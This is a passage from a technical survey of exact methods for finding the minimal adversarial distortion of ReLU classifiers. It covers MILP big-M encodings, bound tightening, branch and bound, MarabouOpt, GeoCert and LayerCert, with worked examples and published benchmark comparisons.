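- If s = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·s becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality reads 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because l is a lower limit on z.
- If s = 1, the inequality h ≤ z − l·(1 − s) becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality reads z ≤ u, which always holds because u is an upper limit on z.

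At z = 0, both values of s are possible and give h = 0. The program therefore allows exactly the same inputs as the original problem, and its smallest r is the minimal distortion for target t.

### Covering every wrong class

The simplest way to find the untargeted minimum is to solve the program once for each wrong class and keep the smallest result. Once one class has produced an adversarial example at distance D, the programs for the other classes can include the constraint r ≤ D. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use the per-class method in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to make test cases for verifiers. They compute a network's exact L-infinity minimum at an input and set queries at slightly smaller radii, where the correct answer must be UNSAT.

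Tjeng and colleagues also show how to cover all wrong classes in one program. They add a variable y for the highest score among the wrong classes and require y ≥ f_c(x′). If the score f_i of wrong class i lies between l_i and u_i, the following constraints make y the maximum:

- y ≥ f_i, for every wrong class i
- y ≤ f_i + (1 − s_i)·(m_i − l_i), for every wrong class i, where m_i is the largest upper limit among the other wrong classes
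- the binary variables s_i add up to 1

The one class with s_i = 1 has y = f_i. Since y is at least as large as every other score, f_i is the maximum. For a class with s_i = 0, the right-hand side is at least m_i, so the constraint excludes nothing.

Some classes need no binary variable. If three wrong classes have scores in the ranges 2 to 5, 1 to 4 and −3 to 1, the third class can never outscore the first, so the program can leave it out. It can also leave out any class whose upper limit is below the lower limit of the original class.

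### Why the encoding needs bounds

The inequality h ≤ u·s forces the output h to zero when the ReLU is inactive (s = 0). When the ReLU is active (s = 1), the inequality becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect because the constant u is large enough that h never exceeds it. Such a constant is called a big-M, and the four inequalities together are the big-M encoding of a ReLU.

A constant that is too small can give a wrong answer. On the example network, if both coordinates stay between −1 and 1, the input of h1 can be as large as 1. If the program used u = 0.5, the constraint h1 ≤ 0.5·s1 would exclude the nearest adversarial point, (5/6, 5/6), where h1 = 2/3, and the solver would report a minimum of 1 instead of 5/6.

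A constant that is too large leaves the answer correct but slows the search. The solver begins with a relaxation in which every s may take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the two upper limits on h, u·s and z − l·(1 − s), are equal at s = (z − l)/(u − l), and this choice allows the largest output:

h = u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The relaxed ReLU therefore allows any pair (z, h) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), while the exact ReLU allows only pairs on the two lower edges. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so halving both l and u reduces it to a quarter.

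### A box from an attack

A decision query fixes the radius in advance, so l and u have to hold only within that radius. In a minimization, the radius is unknown. Limits that hold for every valid image are always safe but loose. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, found minimal-distortion problems considerably harder than problems with a fixed perturbation size, and they attribute this to the unrestricted input region.

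An attack can shrink the region over which the bounds l and u are computed. If it finds an adversarial example at distance D in the norm that the program minimizes, the closest adversarial example is at most D away. The largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) is at most the L2 norm of the changes, which is at most their L1 norm. So in all three norms, no pixel of the closest adversarial example differs from the original by more than D. The program can therefore restrict each pixel j to the range from x_j − D to x_j + D, cut off at 0 and 1, and compute every l and u inside that box.

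The distance used as the box's radius must be measured in the norm being minimized. The gradient attack on the example network found (1, −1), which is at distance 1 in the L-infinity norm and 2 in the L1 norm. The closest adversarial point in the L1 norm is (5/4, 0), which a box of radius 1 would exclude but a box of radius 2 contains.

For L1 problems on images, the box is often useless. For example, Carlini and colleagues' average attack distance of 7.551 gives a box that contains every valid image, because no pixel can change by more than 1. The L1 limit itself is still worth adding as a constraint when computing l and u. If the total change is at most D, the input to a first-layer ReLU can move by at most D times its largest absolute weight, whereas changing every pixel freely could move it by up to the sum of the absolute weights.

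Without an attack, one can guess a radius R for the box and check the result. If the program has no solution in the box, the minimal distortion exceeds R and the box must grow. If the optimum is at most R, it is the true minimum, because any point outside the box has a pixel that differs by more than R, which puts the point more than R away in all three norms. In the L1 and L2 norms, the optimum inside the box can exceed R, so a closer point may lie outside.

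### Interval and linear-programming bounds

Given a box, interval arithmetic computes the limits for each ReLU from those of the layer before it. The lower limit of z = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + b combines each positive weight with the lowest value of its h and each negative weight with the highest. The limits are the tightest possible in the first layer, because the pixels in a box vary independently, but they are looser in later layers.

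Linear programming gives tighter limits by minimizing and then maximizing z for each ReLU over the relaxed encoding of all earlier layers. The tightest method, which Tjeng and colleagues call "full", keeps the binary variables in these two problems. It finds the exact range of z, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs in earlier layers.

The margin g of the example network shows the difference. Over the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, its lower limit is:

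| Method | Lower limit of g |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −3 |
| Linear programming | −1.5 |
| Full | −1 |

Interval arithmetic again combines two maxima that no single input produces together. The linear program uses the same x1 and x2 for both ReLUs, but allows their outputs to rise to the upper edges of their triangles. If g were the input of another ReLU, these numbers would be the candidates for that ReLU's l.

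Tjeng and colleagues point out that an unfinished full computation still gives a usable bound, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues had held. A solver maximizing z always has a proved upper bound on z, which remains valid if the run stops early.

Tighter limits take longer to compute, and for many ReLUs the extra precision has no use. Once the program knows that a ReLU is stable, l and u no longer appear in its constraints. Progressive tightening, introduced by Tjeng and colleagues, exploits this:

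1. Compute the upper limit of z by interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, mark the ReLU as inactive and stop.
2. Compute the lower limit of z by interval arithmetic. If it is at least 0, mark the ReLU as active and stop.
3. If the ReLU is still unstable, repeat both steps with linear programming.

Methods of intermediate speed, such as Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin, could run between interval arithmetic and linear programming. Tsay and colleagues give each linear program five seconds and use the interval bound if it does not finish. The linear programs for one layer can run in parallel, but they need the previous layer's bounds first.

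### Solving the example network

The attack's point (1, −1) gives the box −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1. In this box the input of h1 ranges from −3 to 1 and the input of h2 from −1 to 3, so both ReLUs are unstable. With s1 and s2 as the binary variables, the program is:

minimize r

subject to

- −r ≤ x1 ≤ r and −r ≤ x2 ≤ r
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≤ s1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 + 3·(1 − s1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 + 1, h2 ≤ 3·s2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 + (1 − s2)
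- 3·h1 + h2 ≥ 3

The final constraint requires the margin to be at most zero. Branch and bound solves five linear programs. The upper bound starts at 1, the distance from the original input to the point the attack found.

| Case | Optimum of the relaxation | Point | Lower bound afterwards | Upper bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phase fixed (the root) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| h1 inactive | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
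| h1 active | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 1 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 5/6 | (5/6, 5/6) | 0.75 | 5/6 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | no solution | none | 5/6 | 5/6 |

At the root, the relaxation gives only the trivial lower bound of 0 on the distance. With s1 = s2 = 1/2, it allows h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 3/2 at the starting point, and these values satisfy 3·h1 + h2 ≥ 3. The true values there are h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.

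With h1 inactive, h2 must be at least 3. This forces s2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 2, so r is at least 1. Because both binary variables are integers in this solution, the point is a real adversarial example, and the solver does not need to split the case further.

With h1 active, the first ReLU follows its true formula, but the relaxation still lets h2 rise to 3·(z2 + 1)/4, where z2 is its input. At (0.75, 0.75) this gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, which just satisfies the adversarial condition. The true h2 is 1 and the true margin is 0.5, so the point is not adversarial. But no adversarial point with h1 active can be closer than 0.75. The solver then splits on h2. With h2 active, the minimum distance is 5/6. With h2 inactive, the adversarial condition requires x1 + x2 ≥ 2. Only (1, 1) satisfies this in the box, and h2 is active there, so this case has no solution.

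The lower bound in the table is valid after every step because the cases together cover the whole box, and the relaxation of a case can only underestimate the distance to its nearest adversarial point. The smallest optimum among the cases is therefore a lower bound on the minimal distortion. For a case that the solver has not yet examined, we use the optimum of the case it was split from. The upper bound is the distance to the closest real adversarial example found so far. If the optimum of a case reaches the upper bound, the solver can discard the case without splitting it.

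A run that stops early therefore still returns a bracket, up to small errors from the solver's numerical tolerances. If the example run had stopped after solving three linear programs, it would have proved that the minimum lies between 0.75 and 1. In bisection, by contrast, a query that times out leaves the bracket unchanged, no matter how much of the search it had completed.

A single search has the drawback of using the same box throughout. In the example network, both ReLUs are stable at small radii, so bisection's queries there are easy, whereas the MILP has to treat both as unstable from the start. A better attack reduces this disadvantage. If the attack had found (5/6, 5/6), the smaller box would have raised the root relaxation from 0 to 5/12. With a loose box from −10 to 10, the relaxed optimum drops from 1 to 0 when h1 is inactive and from 0.75 to 0.5 when h1 is active. The solver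 then has to examine all four combinations of phases, which takes seven linear programs.

A radius that a faster method has proved safe can also be added to the program as a constraint, such as r ≥ 5/8. The constraint raises the lower bound immediately but rarely shortens the search, because the solver can discard a case only when that case's optimum reaches the upper bound.

### How much time tight bounds save

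In 2017, Cheng and colleagues reduced the search for the largest tolerated perturbation to an MILP. They developed heuristics for the encoding and ran the solver on several cores, with an almost linear speedup up to a certain number of cores. The same year, Lomuscio and Maganti used an MILP encoding for a feasibility problem. Strong, Wu and colleagues write in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (2021) that the tool, NSVerify, restricts the input to an allowed region and the output to a forbidden one, then checks whether any solution exists.

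Tjeng and colleagues compared these encodings with their own. Cheng and colleagues, like Lomuscio and Maganti, replaced the two limits for each ReLU with one symmetric constant, M, equal to the larger of −l and u. Fischetti and Jo (2018) used separate limits but computed them over all valid inputs, even when the perturbation had to be small. Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, also uses separate limits, but it computes them only over inputs within the permitted perturbation and tightens them progressively.

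None of the earlier tools had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues removed these features from MIPVerify one at a time. They tested on a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. They ran decision queries at a fixed radius of 0.1 rather than minimizing the distance. Each node in the table is one linear program in the search tree, and the times are averages per image.

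| Feature removed | Time for bounds (s) | Solve time (s) | Mean nodes | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Separate limits l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

With every feature enabled, the program spent 98% of its time computing bounds, and more than half the images needed no branching. Without the restricted input region, the solver took about 700 times as long. The bounds in that case apply to every image, so the program computed them only once. The table excludes the 3,593 seconds this took.

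Symmetric constants made solving take about 1,700 times as long. They also greatly increased the time needed to compute bounds, probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the same loose encoding. On the example network, using a symmetric constant of 3 for both ReLUs lowers the bound for the case where h1 is active from 0.75 to 2/3.

These times do not carry over directly to minimization. Minimizing without an attack's distance requires computing l and u over all valid images, as in the row without the restricted region. With a good attack, the box's radius is only somewhat larger than the minimal distortion, but the solver still has to find the exact minimum, whereas a decision query needs only the sign of the margin. The network's training also helped the method by leaving all but 121 of the ReLUs stable, on average, at this radius.

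Run time also depends on the solver. On the same queries, MIPVerify averaged 3.5 seconds per image with the commercial solver Gurobi, 18.9 with the open-source solver Cbc, and 35.8 with GLPK, which is also open source and timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Stronger encodings

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation for a ReLU if l and u are the only information about its input. But the program also knows that z is a weighted sum of variables with limits of their own, and this allows further inequalities. In the example box, the following inequality holds for every real input:

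h2 ≤ 1 − x2 + s2.

If h2 is active, it equals x1 − x2 + 1, which is at most 2 − x2 because x1 is at most 1. If h2 is inactive, it is 0, and 1 − x2 is never negative in the box. The relaxed solution at (0.75, 0.75) has s2 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, which violates the inequality because it limits h2 to 0.75 there. Adding the inequality raises the bound for the case with h1 active from 0.75 to 9/11, or about 0.818, much closer to the true value of 5/6.

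The general form has one inequality for each subset I of the ReLU's inputs. If w_i·x_i lies between L_i and U_i, then

h ≤ Σ_{i in I} (w_i·x_i − L_i·(1 − s)) + s·(b + Σ_{i not in I} U_i).

When I is empty, this inequality is h ≤ u·s, and when I contains every input, it is h ≤ z − l·(1 − s), with l and u from interval arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues proved that the whole family gives the tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. However, a ReLU with n inputs has 2^n such inequalities, and a first-layer MNIST unit has 784 inputs. An equivalent version replaces the inequalities with many additional variables. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that Anderson and colleagues found no significant speedup from it over big-M in their own experiments.

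The partition-based encodings of Tsay and colleagues divide the inputs of each ReLU into N groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. One group gives the big-M encoding, one group per input gives the tightest relaxation, and other values of N give encodings between the two. Each ReLU needs N additional variables, so a small N keeps the linear programs small. The groups work best when they are equal in size and each contains inputs with similar weights.

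The three encodings were tested on finding minimal targeted L1 distortions for MNIST, with the second most likely class as the target. All three used bounds from linear programming, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. The average times cover only the problems that all three encodings solved.

| Hidden layers | Solved: big-M | Solved: 2 groups | Solved: 4 groups | Time: big-M (s) | Time: 2 groups (s) | Time: 4 groups (s) |
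|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 52 | 93 | 89 | 675.0 | 150.9 | 166.6 |
| 2 layers of 75 | 16 | 37 | 31 | 547.3 | 310.5 | 424.0 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 710.8 | 572.9 | 777.9 |

The formulation with two groups solved about twice as many problems as big-M on every network, and four groups never did better than two. This advantage does not extend the method to much larger networks, since doubling the width of both layers cut the number of solved problems from 93 to 13. Using more groups can also reduce the number of problems solved. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with a fixed L-infinity radius of 0.010, big-M solved 40 verification problems, two groups solved 72 and four groups solved 35.

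The distances from the solved problems are also biased. Among the problems that all three encodings solved, the average minimum distance fell from 6.51 on the smallest network to 2.73 on the largest. This doesn't show that wider networks are less robust, because problems may be easier to solve when an adversarial example is nearby, and the average for the largest network covers at most seven problems.

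*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find a faster program for computing the minimal L1 distortion. The model wrote optimization code, the researchers timed Gurobi on each version, and the model revised the code using the solver's statistics. On 100 targeted problems for networks with 40 inputs, 160 hidden units and 20 classes, the best version solved 86 within ten minutes, compared with 71 for the standard encoding, and cut the typical time from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds.

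Part of this gain comes from restoring an older improvement. The standard encoding in the comparison uses one symmetric constant per ReLU, computed over all valid inputs. Yuan and colleagues attribute this encoding to Tjeng and colleagues, who had actually already used separate limits, l and u. The improved encoding uses l and u again. It also splits each input's change into an upward part and a downward part, both non-negative, and minimizes their sum. An L1 program can adopt both changes with almost no extra work.

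Recent work still relies mostly on the big-M encoding. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity and notes that the difficulty of the program depends heavily on l and u. Changing the network before encoding it can also reduce the constants. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) lists several transformations that lead to smaller constants or fewer binary variables. The new network computes exactly the same function, so its minimal adversarial distortion is also the same.

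## Searching activation regions for the nearest adversarial point

An MILP solver finds the minimal adversarial distortion in one search, but it handles a neural network like any other set of constraints. MarabouOpt and GeoCert, which were written for neural networks, also do it in one search. MarabouOpt adds an objective to an existing verifier, while GeoCert explores the network's activation regions outward from the input until it reaches the decision boundary.

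### Turning a verifier into an optimizer

Strong and colleagues built MarabouOpt from the verifier Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm. For a decision query, the linear program for each case has constraints but no objective, and Marabou stops at the first witness it finds.

MarabouOpt searches the same tree of cases, but each linear program now minimizes the distance from the input:

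1. Solve the case's relaxation. Its optimum is a lower bound on the distance to any adversarial point in the case.
2. If the relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the distance of the best witness so far, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the relaxation's point through the network. If it is adversarial, nothing in the case is closer, so record it as the best witness and close the case.
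4. If it is not adversarial, split on an unstable ReLU and add the two new cases to the list.

The search therefore now continues after finding a witness, with that witness's distance as the new upper limit. The lower limit lets step 2 discard more of the remaining cases. When no cases remain, the closest witness found is the closest adversarial example. The search must end because the linear program is exact once every ReLU's phase is fixed.

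An MILP solver also uses branch and bound, so the two programs differ mainly in their relaxations and bounds. Strong and colleagues describe a relaxation that requires an unstable ReLU's output h to be at least 0, at least its input z, and below a fixed limit, but omits the sloping upper edge of the triangle in the MILP encoding. On the example network, with each coordinate between −1 and 1, this weaker relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 when h1 is inactive and 0.5 when h1 is active, compared with 1 and 0.75 for the triangle.

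Tightening the bounds after each split makes up for much of this. In this box, as at radius 0.8, fixing h1 as active makes h2 stable. The relaxation is then exact, so one linear program returns (5/6, 5/6). If the solver then shrinks the box to radius 5/6, it can discard the case where h1 is inactive without solving another linear program, because h2 is at most 8/3 in the smaller box and so the margin in that case is at least 1/3.

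Strong and colleagues outline similar conversions for other kinds of verifier. Reachability tools such as NNV compute the exact set of possible outputs for the whole input region as a union of convex pieces. If the tool records which part of the input space produced each piece, solving one convex program per piece gives the distance to the nearest adversarial point in that part, and the smallest of these distances is the minimum. The hand calculation for the example network used this method on its four activation regions. A trained network can have exponentially many pieces, most far from the input, so it makes sense to examine the nearest ones first.

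### GeoCert: growing a ball from the input

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), examines activation regions in order of their distance from the input. The search is like growing a ball around the input. As long as the ball stays within examined regions and does not touch the decision boundary, every point in it has the original class.

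The program keeps a queue of region walls and pieces of the decision boundary, sorted by their distance from the input.

1. Find the activation region that contains the input. Add its walls to the queue, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside it.
2. Remove the nearest item from the queue.
3. If the item is a piece of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the minimal distortion.
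4. If the item is a wall, enter the region on the other side, unless the program has already examined it. Add that region's walls and decision boundary to the queue, then return to step 2.

The distance to a wall is the distance to the part of it that borders the region. Computing it takes a linear program for the L1 and L-infinity norms or a quadratic program for L2. Crossing a wall normally changes the phase of exactly one ReLU, so the algorithm can derive the new region's linear formulas by changing that phase. Croce and colleagues had sketched the same idea in 2018, but their version checked at most five neighbouring regions.

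In the example network, the starting region has h1 inactive and h2 active. Both of its walls are at L-infinity distance 1/2, with nearest points (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). The region's piece of the decision boundary is at distance 1, at the point (1, −1) that the gradient attack found. The search then takes three steps.

| Step | Item removed | Distance | Region entered | Items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
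| 1 | Wall where h1 becomes active | 1/2 | Both active | Decision boundary at 5/6, wall at 1 |
| 2 | Wall where h2 becomes inactive | 1/2 | Both inactive | Wall at 1 |
| 3 | Decision boundary | 5/6 | None | None |

GeoCert returns the distance 5/6 and the point (5/6, 5/6). It never enters the region with h1 active and h2 inactive, because that region's closest point, (0, 1), is at distance 1.

### Why the first decision boundary is the nearest

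The method is correct because the distances of the removed items never decrease. Suppose the program removes a wall at distance d and enters a new region, and let y be the closest point on one of that region's other walls. The straight line from the input to y must leave the previously examined regions through a wall that was in the queue. That wall is at least d away, because the program always removes the nearest item. Since y lies at or beyond this crossing, it is also at least d away.

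Suppose a piece of the decision boundary reaches the front of the queue at distance d. The line from the input to any adversarial point either crosses the decision boundary inside an examined region or leaves the examined regions through a wall. In both cases it crosses an item in the queue, and every such item is at least d away, so no adversarial point can be closer than d.

By the same argument, a search that stops early still bounds the minimal distortion. The distance to the item at the front of the queue is always a proved lower bound. If the queue contains a piece of the decision boundary, the distance to that piece is an upper bound. After the first step in the example, the front item is at 1/2 and the nearest known piece of the decision boundary is at 5/6, so the minimal distortion lies in [1/2, 5/6].

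An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance U makes the search faster, because the search can then ignore everything further away than U. The search can often rule out a wall without solving a convex program, by checking whether the wall's whole plane misses the box of radius U around the input. A ReLU that is stable throughout this box has no wall inside it.

### Ordering by distance and margin

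When the queue is sorted by distance alone, GeoCert must enter every region that the final ball overlaps, even where the margin is far from zero. Jordan and colleagues therefore propose a second ordering, which sorts points by their distance plus m/L, where m is the margin at the point and L is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The decision boundary is at least m/L away from the point, so the sum accounts for the remaining distance.

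This ordering also finds the true minimum. Along a straight line away from the input, the margin term cannot shrink faster than the distance grows, so their sum never decreases and the earlier proof still applies. On the decision boundary, the margin term is zero, so the sum equals the distance.

In the example, if neither coordinate changes by more than t, the inputs of h1 and h2 change by at most 2t each. The margin changes by at most 3·2t + 2t, so L can be 8. The smallest sum is 1/2 + 2/8 = 3/4 on the wall where h1 becomes active. It is 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8 on the wall where h2 becomes inactive, because the margin there is 3. The program crosses the first wall, finds the decision boundary at 5/6 and stops without crossing the second wall. The lower bound also starts at 3/4 instead of 1/2.

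The saving depends on a tight value of L. With L = 10, the second wall would have a sum of 0.8, so the program would enter the region behind it before reaching 5/6. If there are several wrong classes, each wall also needs a separate program for each wrong class.

### What GeoCert's experiments found

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with an MILP solver on 128 MNIST images and two small networks trained to distinguish 1s from 7s. Both methods ran to completion and found the same minima. The table shows averages over the images, with the lower bound from Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip for comparison.

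| Hidden ReLUs | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact minimum | GeoCert time (s) | MILP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | L-infinity | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.300 | 0.947 |
| 40 | L-infinity | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.031 | 0.689 |
| 70 | L2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.789 | 4.030 |
| 40 | L2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.852 | 5.831 |

The MILP solver was faster in every row, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.9. GeoCert took longer on the network with fewer ReLUs. Its running time depends on how many regions lie between the input and the decision boundary, which the number of ReLUs predicts poorly.

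A second experiment ran each method for five minutes on a network with 60 hidden ReLUs and compared the lower bounds they proved. Neither could finish in that time. GeoCert proved the larger bound for every image. On the five images with published values, its bounds ranged from 1.356 to 2.499, while the MILP bounds were all 1.0 or 2.0.

The MILP verifier's bounds are round numbers because Jordan and colleagues used it to check whether an adversarial point existed within radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If a run proved 2 safe and then timed out at 4, its bound was recorded as 2, even though a query at 2.3 might have succeeded. A MILP that minimizes the distance directly also maintains a lower bound that rises during the search. The experiment is good evidence that GeoCert produces useful bounds quickly, but it probably exaggerates GeoCert's lead over MILP.

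### Searching one layer at a time

LayerCert, from Lim, Urtasun and Yumer's *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the input space into large regions. Within each region, the second layer's ReLUs also switch at flat boundaries, which divide the region further, and so on for every layer.

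LayerCert keeps these larger regions in its queue. When one reaches the front, LayerCert fixes the next layer's phases to those at the region's nearest point and adds the neighbouring regions that differ in one ReLU of the current layer. It looks for the decision boundary only when every layer's phases are fixed. The optimization program for an early layer needs constraints only for the ReLUs up to that layer. LayerCert also computes the distance to each region once, whereas GeoCert may compute distances to several of the region's walls. In the example, GeoCert computes the distance to two walls of the region with h1 active and h2 inactive, and LayerCert would compute only one distance.

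Larger regions also allow faster pruning. If interval bounds prove that the margin stays positive throughout a first-layer region, LayerCert can discard every smaller region inside it. It can also use a linear lower bound on the margin to rule out part of the input space from the start, because points where this bound is positive cannot be adversarial.

Lim and colleagues tested the methods in the L-infinity norm on 12 fully connected networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, using 100 images and a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. A search also stopped once it had proved a radius of 0.3 safe. On a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 programs in 212 seconds. Adding the margin to the ordering reduced this to 1,055 programs and 90 seconds, and LayerCert with both kinds of pruning took 613 programs and 23 seconds. On a network with five layers of 20 ReLUs, GeoCert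 solved only 82 programs. On a network with three layers of 50, or 150 ReLUs in total, every method, including LayerCert, timed out on at least one image.

### Replacing convex programs with projections

Solving the convex programs takes most of the computation in a region search. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids them by measuring the distance to the plane that contains a region's wall, ignoring where the wall ends. In the L2 norm, this takes little more than a dot product, and a GPU can process many regions at once.

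The distance to the plane is never larger than the distance to the wall, so the search cannot miss a region within the radius, but it may enter regions further away. At radius 0.8 on the example network, it would enter the region with h1 active and h2 inactive, because the plane of one of the walls leading there is at distance 1/2, even though the wall itself is at distance 1.

The shortcut can also leave a query unanswered. If the nearest point on an extended piece of the decision boundary lies outside the current region and still has the original class, the true piece may or may not be within the radius. The program then keeps searching the queue for a real adversarial example and returns "unknown" if it finds none. It is therefore an incomplete verifier, although Fromherz and colleagues point out that it could pass these cases to a constraint solver.

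They compared the method with GeoCert and an MILP verifier on L2 decision queries at radius 0.25, using 100 MNIST images per network and a 120-second limit per query. The table gives the number of queries each method answered.

| Hidden layers | Projections | GeoCert | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | 95 | 91 | 67 |
| 6 layers of 20 | 88 | 58 | 0 |
| 9 layers of 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 layers of 40 | 60 | 27 | 0 |

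On the first network, the median query took 0.012 seconds with projections, 11 seconds with GeoCert and 97 seconds with MILP. GeoCert was faster than MILP here, but slower when Jordan and colleagues ran both methods to the exact L2 minimum. The radius probably explains part of the difference, because a ball of radius 0.25 overlaps far fewer regions than one of radius 1.6, roughly the average minimum in the earlier experiment. The networks also differed, since Fromherz and colleagues used adversarial training. GeoCert's advantage on small radii may therefore not extend to finding a minimum far from the input.

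### Timing bisection, MarabouOpt and MILP on the same problems

Strong and colleagues ran three methods on the same problems: bisection with Marabou, MarabouOpt, and the MILP tool MIPVerify. Each run had one processor, 8 GB of memory and a time limit of two hours. Bisection continued until the bracket was narrower than 0.0001.

In the MNIST problems, the task was to find the minimal targeted L-infinity distortion, up to a limit of 0.05, for four networks with 10 or 20 layers and up to 800 ReLUs. The aircraft problems used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and the task was to minimize the change to one input.

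| Problems | Total | Solved: bisection | Solved: MarabouOpt | Solved: MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 29 | 14 | 61 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 225 | 123 | 174 | 138 |

On the aircraft networks, building the optimization into Marabou (MarabouOpt) was clearly better than calling Marabou repeatedly. But on MNIST, bisection solved twice as many problems as MarabouOpt, which Strong and colleagues did not expect and leave for further study. One likely reason is that MarabouOpt has to bound every ReLU over the full radius of 0.05, while bisection starts at 0.025 and moves to smaller radii whenever it finds a witness. Smaller radii leave fewer ReLUs unstable, and bisection needs at most nine queries to reach the required precision.

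The experiment also included 360 problems that maximize a network's output over a fixed input region. MarabouOpt beat bisection on these problems for both sets of networks, by 97 to 82 and by 126 to 120. Because the region is fixed, bisection over the output value cannot benefit from a smaller one. This result is consistent with the explanation above but does not prove it.

Between them, the three methods solved 522 of the 785 problems. MIPVerify solved 86 that neither of the others did, MarabouOpt solved 36 such problems, and bisection solved three, all of them minimum-distortion problems. Running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt side by side would have solved 519. The number of problems solved is a better measure here than average time because each method's average covers a different set of problems, so a method that solves only the easy ones looks fast.

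Tjeng and colleagues had earlier reported a much larger advantage for MILP, with MIPVerify finding minimal targeted L-infinity distortions on MNIST roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues' paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a speedup. Marabou has since narrowed the gap, partly by adopting a version of MIPVerify's progressive bound tightening, so the comparison with Reluplex is a poor guide to current verifiers.

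### Choosing a method today

Most work on verifiers now goes into decision queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks thirteen tools by how many properties they correctly prove or refute within a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, and a timeout earns none. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds by propagating linear functions through the network on a GPU and splits the cases these bounds cannot settle. The ranking does not include Marabou or MIPVerify.

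Bisection can use any of these tools unmodified, which makes it the most practical choice for networks with more than a few hundred unstable ReLUs. The competition does not measure minimum distances, so its ranking does not show how well a tool performs at the difficult radii just below the minimum. Bisection also repeats work across queries, and the conflict reuse of Elsaleh and colleagues removes only part of this repetition.

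For small networks, a direct MILP is usually the better option. It needs no special verifier code, returns the closest point as well as the distance, and still gives lower and upper bounds on the distance if it runs out of time. Even α,β-CROWN uses an MILP formulation for smaller networks, with its own bounds in the encoding. The two approaches can also be combined by using a few bisection queries to lower the upper bound U, then solving an MILP restricted to the box of radius U to find the exact minimum.

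An integrated optimizer like MarabouOpt makes the most sense for networks with few inputs, as in the aircraft problems. Marabou's linear programs are slow compared with bound propagation on a GPU, but the same conversion could work with the faster bounds. In the example, with h1 active and a box of radius 1, bound propagation gives g ≥ 4.5 − 3.75·x1 − 2.25·x2. If neither coordinate changes by more than r, this bound is at least 4.5 − 6r, so an adversarial point must be at least 4.5/6 = 0.75 away. The triangle relaxation needed a linear program to get the same value, which here takes one division.

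GeoCert and LayerCert are practical for networks with up to about a hundred ReLUs, especially in the L2 norm, where the MILP becomes quadratic. They suit users who want a certified lower bound that keeps rising while the program runs. Lim and colleagues did not compare LayerCert with branch-and-bound verifiers, so its speed relative to a well-tuned MILP is unknown.

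## Computing the minimum in L1, L2 and L-infinity

The choice of norm affects the minimal adversarial distortion, the nearest adversarial point and the kind of solver that can find them. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so changing every pixel by the full radius gives the same distortion as changing one. The L1 norm measures the total change, so the smallest perturbation tends to make large changes to a few influential pixels. In the L2 norm, doubling one pixel's change quadruples its contribution to the sum of squares, so the smallest perturbation usually spreads over many pixels and changes the most influential ones most.

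In all three norms, the example network's nearest adversarial point lies in the region with both ReLUs active, where a point is adversarial if 4·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 5.

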